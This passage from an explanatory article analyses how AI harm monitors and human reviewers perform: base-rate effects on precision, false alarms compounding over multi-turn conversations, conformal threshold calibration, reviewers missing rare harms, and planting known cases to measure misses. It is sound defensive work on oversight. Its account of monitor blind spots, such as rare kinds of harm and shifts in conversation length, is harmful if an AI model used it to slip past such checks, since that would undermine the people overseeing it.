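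The 20% is an illustration, not an estimate for Claude, because the real share of exchanges about such weapons could be well above or below 1 in 10,000. Precision can also be far below the limit, since a system that refused 500 exchanges at random would have the same flag rate.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The difference is small for a user with a harmless question, because nearly all queries are harmless, so at most about 0.05% of harmless ones are refused. But the difference matters for precision, which would be zero if all the refused queries were harmless.

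To learn the precision, someone has to read a sample of the refused exchanges. If 20 out of 100 were harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the precision would be about 13% to 29%.

### Many turns, many chances

Most conversations have more than one reply, and a monitor that checks each of them has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the chance is p for each turn and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n turns is

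1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If turns are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per turn becomes 4.9% over a 50-turn conversation. To keep the rate at 0.1% for the whole conversation, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.002% per turn. But turns in the same conversation usually aren't independent. Gao gives limits that hold for any kind of dependence. The rate for the conversation is at least the per-turn rate and at most the per-turn rate times the number of turns, which here means between 0.1% and 5%.

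The effect on precision depends on how the harmful outputs and false flags are spread across conversations. Suppose the million outputs come from 20,000 conversations of 50 turns each, and the monitor has 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate per output. Its precision is 8.7% on single outputs, and the next table shows its precision on conversations.

| Harmful outputs | False flags | Conversations flagged correctly | Conversations flagged wrongly | Precision |
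|---|---|---|---|---|
| One each in 100 conversations | Scattered at random | 95 | about 970 | 9% |
| Ten each in 10 conversations | Scattered at random | 10 | about 975 | 1% |
| One each in 100 conversations | Every turn of 20 conversations | 95 | 20 | 83% |

In the first row, precision barely changes, because counting by conversation raises the base rate and the false-positive rate by nearly the same factor, about 50. In the second row, a few users account for all the harm, so there are far fewer harmful conversations to find. In the third row, the false flags all fall on the same few people, such as a nurse who asks about overdoses all day, which improves precision but is very bad for those people.

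### Setting one threshold for the whole conversation

An operator who calibrates on whole conversations does not have to guess how dependent the turns are on one another. The monitor that Schirmer and colleagues tested is calibrated this way. It scores the text so far at every step and raises an alarm the first time the score passes a fixed threshold, so a conversation triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score passes that threshold.

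To set the threshold, one runs the monitor on n harmless conversations and counts how many, k, would trigger an alarm. The most sensitive threshold allowed is the one at which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget

With 999 harmless conversations and a false-alarm budget of 1%, at most nine may trigger an alarm. The calculation adds 1 to the number of alarms to correct for the limited sample, which keeps the false-alarm rate within budget on average over possible calibration samples. A stricter version keeps it within budget for, say, 95% of such samples, but lowers recall. For a budget of 0.01%, even the version that holds only on average needs 9,999 harmless conversations with no alarms among them.

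Schirmer and colleagues compared this single threshold with a more complex method that learns how harmful and harmless conversations differ at each step. In conversations where people tried to make a model misbehave, one version of the complex method caught more harm, but the single threshold raised its alarms earlier. On mathematical reasoning, the single threshold caught wrong solutions about halfway through. The quality of the scores mattered much more than the method. At a false-alarm budget of about 30%, recall was over 90% using a separate verifier's scores and about 50% using the model's own token probabilities.

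*Conformal risk control*, the statistical method behind the average version, also works for AI agents. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) calibrates on complete records of an agent's steps, including searches and tool calls. It points out that a high overall risk can come from several moderate risks, even if the final answer looks fine.

The guarantee holds only if new conversations resemble the calibration ones, including in length. If an operator calibrates to a 1% false-alarm rate on 10-turn conversations and users then start having 50-turn conversations, the rate rises to 4.9%, assuming the turns are independent.

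The method also controls the false-positive rate, not precision. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate and 80% recall has a precision of 29% if 100 of the 20,000 conversations are harmful, but only about 4% if 10 are.

### Human reviewers as the last stage

The last stage is often a human reviewer, and reviewers also make both kinds of error. Suppose they recognize 90% of the harmful outputs they see and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results when they review the flags from three of the systems discussed so far.

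| Source of the flags | Flags to review | Share harmful before review | Share harmful among confirmed flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, 95% recall and 1% false positives | 10,094 | 0.9% | 15% |
| Cascade whose second stage errs on 2% of escalated harmless outputs | about 1,085 | 8% | 61% |
| Cascade whose second stage errs on 0.1% of them | about 135 | 63% | 97% |

In the first row, most of the outputs that a reviewer confirmed as harmful are actually harmless. Human review multiplies the odds that an output is harmful by 18, which isn't enough when those odds start at 1 to 105. An operator who bans users based on confirmed flags would need better reviewers, a second reviewer who makes different errors, or a more precise monitor.

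Workload varies just as much. At five minutes per flag, review takes 841 hours for the single monitor, 90 for the worse cascade and 11 for the better one. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, says in a report on content moderation that flagged items typically wait for review, because the number of moderators is limited and the number of flags is large and fluctuates. Online services therefore commonly use algorithms to decide what moderators see first. In *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, a study of harmful suicide content, a model filters posts before moderators see them, partly because reading everything would tire them.

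### Do reviewers miss what is rare?

Research on visual search suggests that reviewers recognize a smaller share of harmful outputs when those outputs are rarer, but the table assumes they recognize 90% however rare the outputs are. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people become much less accurate as targets become rarer. Misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. That paper also lists many later studies that found the same pattern.

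Experts also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during routine work than in that session. Because the cases were the same, their difficulty can't explain the difference.

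For a reviewer of flagged outputs, the targets are the harmful ones, and their share is the monitor's precision. If reviewers missed harmful outputs at the rates Wolfe's participants missed targets, they would find about 67 of the 95 harmful outputs that the single monitor flags at 0.9% precision, and about 80 of the 85 that the better cascade flags at 63% precision. Reviewers would therefore catch more harmful outputs with the cascade, even though it passes fewer of them on.

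This is only an illustration, because the experiments used images, while reviewers of language models read text. Part of the effect comes from people ending their search too soon, which seems less likely with a three-sentence reply than with a long record of an agent's actions. But repetition can also bias professional moderators. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, moderators rated news headlines they had seen before as more accurate than new ones, whether or not the headlines were true.

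Reviewers may miss an unusual kind of harm even when overall precision is high. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Reviewers who mostly see fraud might therefore overlook a rare flagged output about a pathogen.

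### Planting known cases

Researchers have tried many remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts that include making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Neither eliminated the effect. Having two people search has given mixed results.

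Adding known targets helps. In one study's first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which had a T. Mixing in 50 more displays, with feedback after each, made the students find more of the original targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in earlier research a similar method, which used bursts of frequent targets, also raised false alarms.

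An operator could do the same by planting known harmful outputs in the review queue. For the monitor with 10,094 flags, about 1,000 planted cases would raise the share of harmful outputs in the queue from 0.9% to 10% and add a tenth to the workload. The planted cases would have to cover different kinds of harm. When Becker and colleagues had students look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. Planting only dangerous recipes therefore might not help reviewers notice threats.

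Why this works is still uncertain. Becker and colleagues think it makes targets seem more common, which draws people's attention to things that look like them. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and often asked them whether their minds had been on the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rarer. If that's right, shorter shifts might also help, although the experiment didn't test them.

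Planted cases also let an operator measure how many harmful outputs reviewers miss, which the operator can't learn from their decisions alone. Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Screeners who miss too many in a month have to take more training.
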